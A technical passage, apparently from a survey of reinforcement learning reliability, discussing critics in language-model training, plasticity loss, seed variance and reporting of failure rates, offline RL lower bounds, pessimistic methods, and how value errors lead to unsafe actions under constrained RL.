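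The full recipe also stops rescaling advantages to a standard size in every batch, because rescaling amplifies noise once the model answers nearly everything correctly. With the same total number of answers, the recipe outperformed a group method on 40,300 mathematics problems. It also outperformed the group method on one of two 30-billion-parameter models and matched it on the other. On the first model, a version with an unbounded critic and rescaled advantages stopped improving on the AIME after 100 steps. The comparison excludes the critic's extra memory and computation, and bounding the critic's output requires a known range of rewards.

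Hou and colleagues found that the critic also has to keep up with the policy. They updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. Their method scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same rule for discarding tokens. On a test of fixing real software bugs, their method scored 29.8% and GRPO scored 27.0%. Training all of the critic's layers lowered the AIME score to 90.6%, and replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's recent rewards lowered it to 79.8%. These scores average repeated tests of a trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

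Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, provide the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They measured how closely an update's direction matches the true policy gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. For B attempts per update, the match is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures the noise, and c is the match that remains after averaging removes the noise. A bootstrapped critic usually reduces ν, but its errors also reduce c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 1,000 attempts per update, PPO's match is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.45. GRPO has the higher match above about 12,000 attempts per update.

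Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. PPO outscored GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the two methods were level with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO needed 18–29% less computation than PPO for the same result. The researchers did only one training run for each setting.

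Most of the successful critics bootstrap very little. Wei, Hou and Qi and their colleagues all trained them on final rewards alone and, in the policy's advantages, adapted λ to the length L of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

With α = 1.5, the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token, whatever the length. Wei and colleagues also ran simulated control tasks, where removing bootstrapping changed PPO's score by less than 0.004 compared with this setting. The critic helped in those tasks almost entirely by providing a better baseline.

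### How far the evidence carries over

Reducing bootstrapping repeatedly made critics more stable, which supports the earlier explanation of why value estimates go wrong. These results also show that an agent can learn at very large scale without the full triad. But several features of language-model training make bootstrapping easier to avoid.

A developer can give a model the same prompt 16 times, but a doctor can't restart a patient's treatment from the same point. The pretrained model must also succeed sometimes. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, about 98% of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct one. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that once training is stable, different training recipes bring the same starting model to similar final performance. This is encouraging for repeatability, but an agent that starts from random weights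 has no pretrained abilities to build on.

A single reward at the end also limits the noise in the gradient estimate. Wei and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the simplest policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. When rewards accumulate at every step, the usual bound grows with the cube of the number of steps. A controller whose task never ends gets no final score, so it can't simply drop bootstrapping.

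Evidence from ordinary control tasks is less favourable to critic-free training. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites experiments from *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) as evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic in these tasks. In Wei and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot, PPO with a lightly bootstrapped critic still led after 200-step episodes, even with 65,536 attempts per update.

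Developers can also watch the reward during training and return to a saved copy of the model if the reward collapses. This option isn't available for a system that learns during live operation. Hou and colleagues report scores for plain GRPO from before its collapse, so a method can have respectable published results even though its training failed.

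## Training that fails although the values stay bounded

An agent can stop learning, or even lose what it has learned, while its value estimates stay within a plausible range. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used 50 million steps of PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk forwards. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode, although neither the robot nor the floor had changed.

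One proposed cause of such failures is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns new targets less well than it once did. An agent needs plasticity even in a fixed task, because its policy visits new states and earns different returns as it improves.

The same problem occurs without any value estimates. Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. Classification involves no bootstrapping, so the deadly triad can't explain this result.

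### Inactive units, large weights and redundant features

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity at intervals during training. They gave the critic new targets, equal to its current predictions plus random offsets between −1 and 1, and recorded the share of the error it removed in a fixed number of steps. If the mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this share, the plasticity, is 0.8.

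Three changes inside the network often accompany the loss:

- Units become inactive. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training example, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, so it stops learning.
- Weights grow. Large weights can make the error much steeper in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the steep directions then makes slow progress in the rest.
- The features fall in *rank*, which counts the independent patterns among them. If 64 units all rise and fall together, the next layer has in effect one feature to work with.

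All three appeared in the walking robot's networks, but they may be symptoms of plasticity loss rather than its causes. In one of Dohare and colleagues' classification tests, dropout made plasticity loss worse even though all three measures were much the same as in ordinary training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues trained policies by randomly changing the weights and selecting the policies that scored best. Inactive units did not accumulate, and large weight changes did not reduce plasticity. This suggests that these symptoms come from gradient-based training rather than from changes in the task.

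### Overfitting to early experience

A replay buffer starts empty, so the agent trains on its earliest transitions more often than on later ones. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case. They let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

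In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent that started with the first agent's replay buffer learned quickly, so the data was good enough and the first agent's network had failed to learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Resetting SAC's networks every 200,000 steps raised its typical score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656, with ten seeds per task. For DrQ, which learns from images, the score rose from 569 to 762. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance.

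Hussing and colleagues later found exploding values in a very similar experiment, so some apparent overfitting is really value divergence. Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for both problems in SAC agents with noisy sensors. The values of ordinary SAC diverged on a running quadruped with the most noise. On a walking humanoid, they found no comparable overestimation, but many agents still failed.

Across the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with sensor noise. Adding layer normalisation to resets lowered scores at every noise level, so combining two helpful remedies can work less well than using one alone. These comparisons used only five seeds per setting.

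Performance drops after each reset and recovers as the agent relearns. This does little harm in a simulator but could be dangerous in live operation. *AltNet* (2025) describes an earlier method that keeps several networks and resets one at a time.

### Replacing units gradually

Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* replaces individual units instead of whole layers. It scores each unit by a running average of

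|output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

and occasionally reinitialises the lowest-scoring unit. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no immediate effect on the network's output. In one image classifier, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates.

With this method and a slight penalty on the weights, the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. A weight penalty alone reduced the decline but made the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a hard limit on the weights instead. With this limit, PPO kept improving on simulated robots where its performance otherwise fell, but the published comparison leaves out robots on which ordinary PPO did not decline.

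A longer test in 2026 found that replacing units can itself cause instability. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a similar robot for 400 million steps and changed the floor's friction every 20 million. Their own method moves each unit's incoming weights part of the way back towards random starting values:

w ← (1 − r) w + r × (new random weights)

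It also shrinks the outgoing weights by the same fraction r, which is at most 1.5% by default and smaller for units that contribute more to learning. McCutcheon and colleagues defined a collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak that lasted at least 4 million steps. By that definition, this was the only method without a collapse in any of 15 runs. With a threshold of 4,000 points, more than 40% of runs collapsed with ordinary Adam and with each method that fully replaces units. With a threshold of 10,000, two of those methods had no collapses either, partly because their peaks were too low for such a fall.

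The test also used deliberately small batches of experience. Larger batches delayed the collapse of ordinary PPO, so the failure rate depends on the available computing power as well as the algorithm.

No remedy works best in every setting. Nisioti and colleagues compared evolutionary methods with PPO and three PPO variants designed to preserve plasticity, in 18 settings with changing tasks. They scored each method on how well it learned new tasks minus how much it forgot old ones. An evolutionary method significantly outperformed every reinforcement learning method in eight settings, and no reinforcement learning method significantly outperformed the evolutionary ones in any of the 18.

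### Sudden collapse late in training

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) found that PPO's performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. More passes over each batch of data sped up the deterioration. In the game Phoenix, the critic's features still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so the critic did not cause the collapse.

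The policy network's last hidden layer had become entirely inactive. Only the constant terms in the output layer still affected its output, so it gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Unlike in the entropy collapse of language models, the policy's entropy was high, so an alarm for low entropy would not have gone off.

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent large policy changes, but Moalla and colleagues found that it stops working as the network's features deteriorate. When the features of different states become similar, an update for one state changes the policy in all of them, and clipping doesn't limit these changes. Once the network's units are inactive, further training can't restore it. Penalising changes in the inputs to the policy network's units reduced the problem.

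With continuous actions, a decline in random exploration may also contribute. PPO usually draws these actions from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, tends to fall during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the maximum curvature of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ². Gradient descent is normally stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by that curvature. Halving σ therefore cuts the largest safe step to a quarter or less, so a step size that worked for millions of updates can become too large.

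Language-model training can fail in a similar way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs that are stable for about 80 steps and then collapse because the learning rate stays at its peak while entropy falls. The paper recommends lowering the learning rate over time and stopping the run if entropy gets too low.

### Different seeds, different results

A *random seed* determines the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions and the order in which the agent sees its data. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies for a simulated hovering task. With five different seeds, the standard deviation of the final return was 7% of the mean. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but training may still fail with a different seed.

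In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms, which shows how misleading a few runs can be.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues followed this up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), using 100 runs per game on an Atari benchmark. They found that scores based on a few runs were often too uncertain to support the published rankings. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and using the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the scores. This measure is steadier but leaves out the worst failures, as it did in the Gi-TD tests.

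Detecting a smaller difference between two methods takes more runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a researcher needs about 16 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point improvement at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 100 runs of each.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used 20 training runs with different random seeds on eight simulated safety tasks to measure how uncertain a mean result is when it comes from only a few runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three runs can also give a narrow interval by chance. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three happened to agree.

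Some of the variation between runs comes from evaluation rather than training. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between runs for agents with memory and 37% for agents without it. In 8 of 30 runs with memory, retesting the same saved network with different random numbers changed whether the agent was judged to have learned the task. More test episodes would reduce this noise but would not make training more consistent.

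The results of some kinds of training vary much less. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), agents learned from fixed datasets to reach specified goals, and their success rates typically had a standard deviation of only 3 to 8 percentage points between seeds. A fixed dataset removes one source of variation, since a bad early policy can't collect bad data.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

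Even with enough seeds, a comparison may hold only for one length of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared standard Atari algorithms after 100,000 interactions and in training runs of up to 200 million frames. Algorithms that learn a whole distribution of possible returns, such as C51 and IQN, did well with plenty of data. With little data, the simpler *dueling* network had the best median score. It estimates the value of a state and the advantages of its actions separately. These are some of the scores after 100,000 interactions, as percentages of the gap between random and human play:

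| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| Double Q-learning | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |

The choice of average matters too, because double Q-learning has the best mean.

Korkmaz explains the reversal using a bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. For linear value functions with d features, the regret after K episodes grows roughly as

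d √K + √d × I × K

where I measures how badly the features fit. A small model might have d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes it gives 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead. The bound describes worst cases for linear functions, so it can't predict where two neural networks would change places.

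Choosing the wrong baseline can exaggerate progress. The DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over a baseline derived from an algorithm that had excelled with abundant data. Korkmaz found that DrQ's published score was only 11% better than that of the plain dueling network it was built on. When Agarwal and colleagues reran DrQ with more seeds, its score fell below the dueling network's.

### What a reliability claim would have to report

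Suppose one training run in twenty produces a dangerous policy. The chance that ten independent runs include no dangerous policy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same calculation also shows how little a clean record proves:

| Runs, none dangerous | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 20 | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
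|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 15 | 46% | 18% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 1% |

McCutcheon and colleagues' 15 runs without a collapse are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

The calculation assumes that testing always exposes a dangerous policy. If tests catch only half of dangerous policies, they will find none in ten runs 78% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below a limit, so a policy with one very high-cost episode among many harmless ones could still pass.

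A claim that a training method is reliable should therefore state how many runs failed out of how many, with an upper limit on the failure rate. The developer should define failure before seeing the results, include crashed runs in the count, and report the worst runs individually. The runs should use different seeds from those used to choose the settings, as McCutcheon and colleagues' tests did.

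The claim also has to include the length of training and the rule for stopping. A report covering only the first 3 million steps of the walking robot's training would have left out the collapse. A developer can legitimately save the best policy before a collapse if separate tests can identify it, but the published failure rate should then apply to the whole procedure, including the selection of that policy.

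A developer who will deploy just one frozen policy can test that policy directly, so the failure rate of other runs matters less. It matters more if the developer retrains regularly, since every new run could produce a dangerous policy. If one run in twenty did, a company that retrained every month and couldn't detect the bad policies by testing would have a 46% chance of deploying at least one within a year.

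## What no algorithm can guarantee

Most of the failures described so far are specific to one method. TD learning can diverge in the two-state example and settle on wrong values in Kolter's process, but minimising the Bellman error gives correct or nearly correct values from the same data. Repeating a training run can expose an unreliable method, but it can't help when the data do not contain the answer, because then every method must fail.

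Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, describe a problem that differs only slightly from the two-state example. The first state has the feature γ and leads to the second with no reward. The second state has the feature 1 and leads back to itself, with an unknown reward r at every step. The second state is worth r/(1 − γ) and the first is worth γ times that, so the weight r/(1 − γ) gives both values exactly.

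Suppose the dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. The TD error on that step is γw − γw, which is zero for every weight w. If r lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the first state could be worth anything from 0 to 9, and more copies of the same step would not narrow that range.

### Realizability and coverage

This problem meets two conditions that would be enough in ordinary regression. *Realizability* means that some setting of the weights gives the true values. *Feature coverage* means that the data vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, the average of x(s, a)x(s, a)ᵀ over the data has no eigenvalue close to zero. If there are d features and no feature vector is longer than 1, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 1/d.

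In regression, the data include noisy measurements of the quantity to be predicted. Under both conditions, the squared error in the weights then shrinks as d/n with n samples, and the predictions become accurate even for inputs unlike the training data. In the example by Amortila and colleagues, the only feature has an average square of 0.81, well above zero, but the data only relate one unknown value to another.

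### Ninety-five trillion samples

If every episode ends after H steps, learning may be possible in principle but need an absurd amount of data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed the best possible feature coverage, with a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d. They also assumed realizability for every policy, not just the one being evaluated. They still found problems in which any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. For d = 10, leaving out a constant factor, this gives:

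| Steps per episode | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 95 trillion |

The 20-step problem has only 120 states and two actions, yet collecting 95 trillion samples would take about three years at a million samples per second.

Each of its 20 levels has five ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next level's special state and the other to an ordinary state. The data contain both actions in every ordinary state, but no special states. Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where the reward is +1 or −1 with an average of r₀.

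The special state's value depends on the features. The action that leads to the special state has a separate feature in each of the five ordinary states. The special state has all five features at once, each equal to 1/√5 so that the vector has length 1. If that action is worth q in each ordinary state, the special state must be worth

5 × q/√5 = √5 q ≈ 2.24 q

At the last level q is r₀, so the special state is worth 2.24 r₀. One level earlier, the action that leads there is also worth 2.24 r₀, which makes that level's special state worth 5 r₀. After 20 levels the factor is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. An episode that starts in the first special state is therefore worth 0 if r₀ is 0, but 1 if r₀ is 1 in 9.8 million. Detecting such a small average among rewards of +1 and −1 takes about 1/r₀², or 95 trillion, samples.

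Estimation errors grow in the same way. With N samples, the error at the last level is about 1/√N, and each step backwards multiplies it by 2.24. Fitting the levels one after another by least squares gives an estimate that is right on average but varies enormously. A better algorithm would not help, because nothing else in the data depends on r₀. An agent that could act in the environment itself would need only one episode to tell whether r₀ is positive or zero, since the first special state immediately gives a reward of 0.55 if it is positive and nothing if it is zero.

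### Data from states that no policy can reach

Collecting data from the special states would make this problem easy. *Concentrability*, a stricter form of coverage, requires such data. It holds when no policy reaches any state-action pair with a probability more than C times that pair's share of the data. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability together are still not enough, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

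Their problem involves one real decision. The first action leads to a known reward. The second leads to one of many intermediate states, drawn at random from a hidden subset. States in the subset lead either to a good outcome or to a worthless one. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, but the data include them anyway. They lead either to the worthless outcome or to a third one, whose reward the data never show. There are two possible versions of the problem:

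| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good outcome from inside the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Good outcomes overall | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes overall | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Best action | first | second |

The overall frequencies are identical, so the learner can distinguish the versions only if the same intermediate states appear repeatedly in its data. With enough states, such repeats are too rare. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, 50,000 samples are not enough, even though C is only 16 and the learner is given two value functions, one of which is correct.

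The two theorems rest on different assumptions. Wang, Foster and Kakade's theorem assumes that the data miss states the policy visits, and the difficulty grows with the length of the episode. In Foster and colleagues' theorem, the data include every reachable state, but the difficulty still grows with the number of states, even when episodes last three steps. This second result also requires random transitions, because minimising the Bellman error succeeds under concentrability and realizability when each action has only one possible outcome.

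The difficulty does not depend on unreachable states either. In a second theorem, real policies collect the data, and the number of samples needed still grows with the number of states, unless it is already exponential in C or in 1/(1 − γ).

### Conditions that make learning possible

Learning becomes feasible if the data are close enough to what the evaluated policy would produce. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise condition for tasks without a fixed end in which values are linear in the features. For every weighted sum of the features, the average square over the next state-action pairs must be less than 1/γ² times the average square over the current pairs, where γ is the discount factor. The data must also cover the features of the starting states.

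In the two-state example with equal updating, these averages are 4 and 2.5, so their ratio is 1.6. The limit is 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99. On-policy data has a ratio of 1, so at a high discount factor the condition allows very little departure from on-policy data.

The other condition concerns the class of functions that the learner can represent. The class is *Bellman complete*, or closed under the Bellman backup, if using any function in it to compute the average targets gives another function in the class. Each regression can then fit its average targets exactly, so errors add up instead of multiplying. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that the error is then roughly

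H² √(m/N)

where N is the number of transitions and m measures the mismatch between the data and the policy. With the best feature coverage, m is at most d. For d = 10 and H = 20, an error of 0.5 would take about 6.4 million transitions, leaving out constants and smaller terms, compared with 95 trillion in the hard problem.

But completeness is difficult to arrange, because enlarging the function class can break it. In the two-state example, a class containing only the zero function is complete, because all rewards are zero. Adding the functions (w, 2w) breaks completeness, since their targets are the same for both states. Using a full table restores it. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, considers completeness too strict to hold in practice and studies partial violations. If the true values are in the class, a violation need not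 leave a permanent error, but it increases the amount of data needed.

Complete records of episodes can also help. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) prove that about C³H⁷d³/ε² whole trajectories are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, assuming concentrability and linear values for every policy. For d = 10, H = 20, C = 2 and ε = 1, that is about 10 trillion trajectories. This bound grows far more slowly with H than an exponential, but it is still too large to be reassuring in practice. The number actually needed may be much smaller.

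### Can anyone check the conditions?

A developer can check the distribution-shift condition if the features are fixed and the policy is known. Both averages can be computed from the data, using the features of each recorded pair and of the action the policy would choose next. The developer can also estimate Duan and Wang's mismatch m and compute their confidence bound, but the bound is valid only if the function class is complete.

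The data can sometimes refute completeness. If a more flexible formula predicts the targets much better on held-out transitions, the original class is probably not complete. A good fit can't confirm completeness, because completeness also concerns states outside the data and every function the learner might use as a target. A good fit can't confirm realizability either. In Wang, Foster and Kakade's hard problem, the data would look the same if the special states gave rewards that did not match their features. Checking concentrability requires knowing which states other policies would reach, which the learner can't tell in Foster and colleagues' problem.

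### Errors with pretrained features

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested whether errors also multiply in ordinary control tasks with good features. They trained DQN or TD3 on six simulated tasks and set out to evaluate the final policy. Their features came from the last hidden layer of the trained value network, which should represent that policy's values well. They then collected a million samples from the policy and added data from other policies.

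Adding data usually made the estimates worse. These are the typical errors of a least-squares form of TD learning when the extra data came from random actions:

| Extra random samples | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The average true values were 321 and 337, so the largest errors were about 5% and 20%. Fitted Q-iteration, which DQN resembles when its target network changes slowly, did much worse in some tests. The researchers added a million samples from one of four weaker policies and tested whether the estimates were accurate enough to tell the two policies apart. In 19 of 24 cases, the typical error was larger than the difference between the policies' values, and in nine it exceeded 1,000.

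These tests favoured the algorithms, because at least a third of the data came from the evaluated policy and the researchers chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest error, which requires knowing the true values. The experiments show that two standard methods can amplify errors in ordinary tasks. But they do not show that the problems were unsolvable, since discarding the extra data would have restored the original accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that importance weighting would have worked with correct weights.

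### Pessimism and its price

Choosing a new policy from fixed data is harder than evaluating a given one, because the learner tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. *Pessimistic* methods avoid actions that the data do not support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several, including TD3+BC, which also trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and IQL, which learns values only from actions in the data.

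Conservative Q-learning lowers the values themselves. In each state, its usual form adds this penalty to the squared TD error:

c × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions]

The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty lowers high values, unless the data contain those actions often. For a table with fixed targets y, and half the squared error as the loss, the solution is

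Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − c [p(a)/μ(a) − 1]

Here μ(a) is the action's share of the data in that state, and p(a) is the share it would get from a softmax over the learned values.

Suppose the bus manager replaced only 10% of high-mileage engines. The true values are 4.31 for replacing and 4.08 for keeping. If the targets equal these values and c is 0.1, the learned values are about 3.95 for replacing and 4.12 for keeping. The agent therefore never replaces a high-mileage engine, which lowers the engine's long-run value from 4.31 to 2. More records in the same proportions would not correct this unless the developer also reduced c.

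A pessimistic learner needs less coverage from its data. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give the first guarantee for conservative Q-learning with function approximation that requires the data to cover only the best policy, not every policy. The guarantee also requires realizability, completeness and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the best policy is the one that scores highest after subtracting that penalty. It does not ensure that the learner will find a better policy that the data barely cover.

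Without that penalty or some other extra condition, even realizability, completeness and coverage of the best policy are not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove this with a problem in which the learner can estimate the optimal values almost exactly and still be unable to identify the best action. The learner first chooses between two actions whose average rewards are ½ and ½ + Δ. The better action leads to a state where a familiar action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the familiar action gives 0, one of two untried actions gives 1, and the other gives −2.

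An optimal agent would know which untried action to take, so the two first choices differ in optimal value by only Δ. A cautious learner would take the familiar action, so it would lose about 1 in value by making the wrong first choice. If there are so many states that the learner can't tell where each choice leads, it needs about 1/Δ² samples to find the right first choice, or a million when Δ is 0.001.

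The kind of pessimism also matters. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for the values of actions x and y:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 | 0 |
| Second possibility | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One common approach assumes that the possibility with the lower best value is true. Here that is the second, so the approach chooses y, which loses 1 if the first is true. Choosing the action with the better worst case gives x, which loses at most 0.02. Liu, Snyder and Wei develop a method that guards against such large losses using only a set of plausible optimal value functions.

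### Are real tasks like the worst cases?

A lower bound shows that some problem in a class is hard, not that a typical one is. The hard problems have carefully chosen features and rewards, and real tasks may have helpful structure that the theorems do not assume. In the tests with pretrained features, fitted Q-iteration distinguished the policies on HalfCheetah in all four comparisons. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues also point to successful applications and say that their findings do not make offline learning impossible.

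One way to test this reply is to measure how fast errors multiply on real datasets. When the value function is linear in the features, t rounds of fitted Q-iteration multiply the initial error in the weights by (γL)ᵗ, where L is a matrix computed from the recorded features and the features of the policy's next actions. If γL has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1, the error can grow exponentially. In a simulation with 100 random features and γ = 0.99, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues found that the powers of L grew at almost the same rate as the actual error.

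A large eigenvalue would show only that fitted Q-iteration is unsuitable. To learn whether the task itself is hard, researchers would have to test several kinds of algorithm, including importance weighting, on the same data, and vary the length of the task and the distance between the data and the policy. They would also have to choose all settings from the data alone. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues note that developers of offline methods often tune them by running the resulting policies, and that many benchmark datasets do not carefully control how diverse the data are.

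The final step would be to run the chosen policy and compare its actual return with the prediction. That is easy in a simulator, but in medicine it would mean trying an unproven policy on patients.

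## How value errors turn into unsafe behaviour

A critic can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to a harmful action, because the policy favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose a critic rates 100 possible doses of a drug. It correctly rates 99 of them between 0 and 5, but it rates the last, a dangerous dose worth −20, at 6. The average error is only 0.26, but the policy picks the dangerous dose every time, where the error is 26. If doctors never gave that dose, a test on their records would show no error.

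### Policies that exploit their critics

Large errors can also be harmless, such as when every value in the engine example is 100 too high. But if the values of all the actions in just one state are wrong, bootstrapping can cause a wrong choice in another state. Suppose both values for a low-mileage engine are 0.3 too low. The manager still correctly keeps it. But replacing a high-mileage engine leads to a low-mileage one, so the target for replacing drops by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, from 4.31 to 4.04. Keeping the high-mileage engine is worth 4.08, so the manager stops replacing engines.

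Agents that learn from a fixed dataset are the most exposed to value errors. Their training targets include the estimated value of the next action the policy would choose, and the dataset may contain no similar action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and notes that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. According to *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), such errors can push the policy towards unfamiliar actions.

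*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes how repeated rounds of training compound the problem, because each new policy exploits the inflated values that bootstrapping has passed back to earlier states. The errors act like extra rewards, so if an action really earns −1 and the critic's error adds 2, the agent learns to seek it out as though it earned 1. An agent that learns online usually corrects the estimate after it tries the action and gets a poor reward, but this doesn't undo any damage the action caused.

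*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that the recorded actions in D4RL's simulated control tasks averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, while the actions the critic rated highest were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. An action at the edge means full torque for a robot, and could mean the largest allowed dose for a drug.

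### Putting a price on unsafe actions

Developers can keep safety separate from reward. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, such as 1 whenever a robot is inside a hazard. The aim is the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual actor-critic version, which trains one critic to predict future reward and a second, the *cost critic*, to predict future cost. The actor then maximises

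Q_R(s, a) − λ Q_C(s, a)

where Q_R and Q_C are the two predictions. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. If an action brings 3 more units of reward and 2 more of cost, it is worth taking when λ is below 1.5. Training adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

Here η is a step size and C is the estimated cost of the current policy. The penalty weight rises while C is above the limit and falls while C is below it.

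Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost critic always predicts 80% of the true cost. The multiplier stops rising once the predicted cost falls to 25, when the true cost is 25/0.8 = 31.25. The critic still ranks every action correctly by cost, and a multiplier 25% higher would exactly compensate for its error. But training doesn't raise the multiplier that far, because it compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still useful if they rank actions correctly, whereas a slight error in the cost estimate can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

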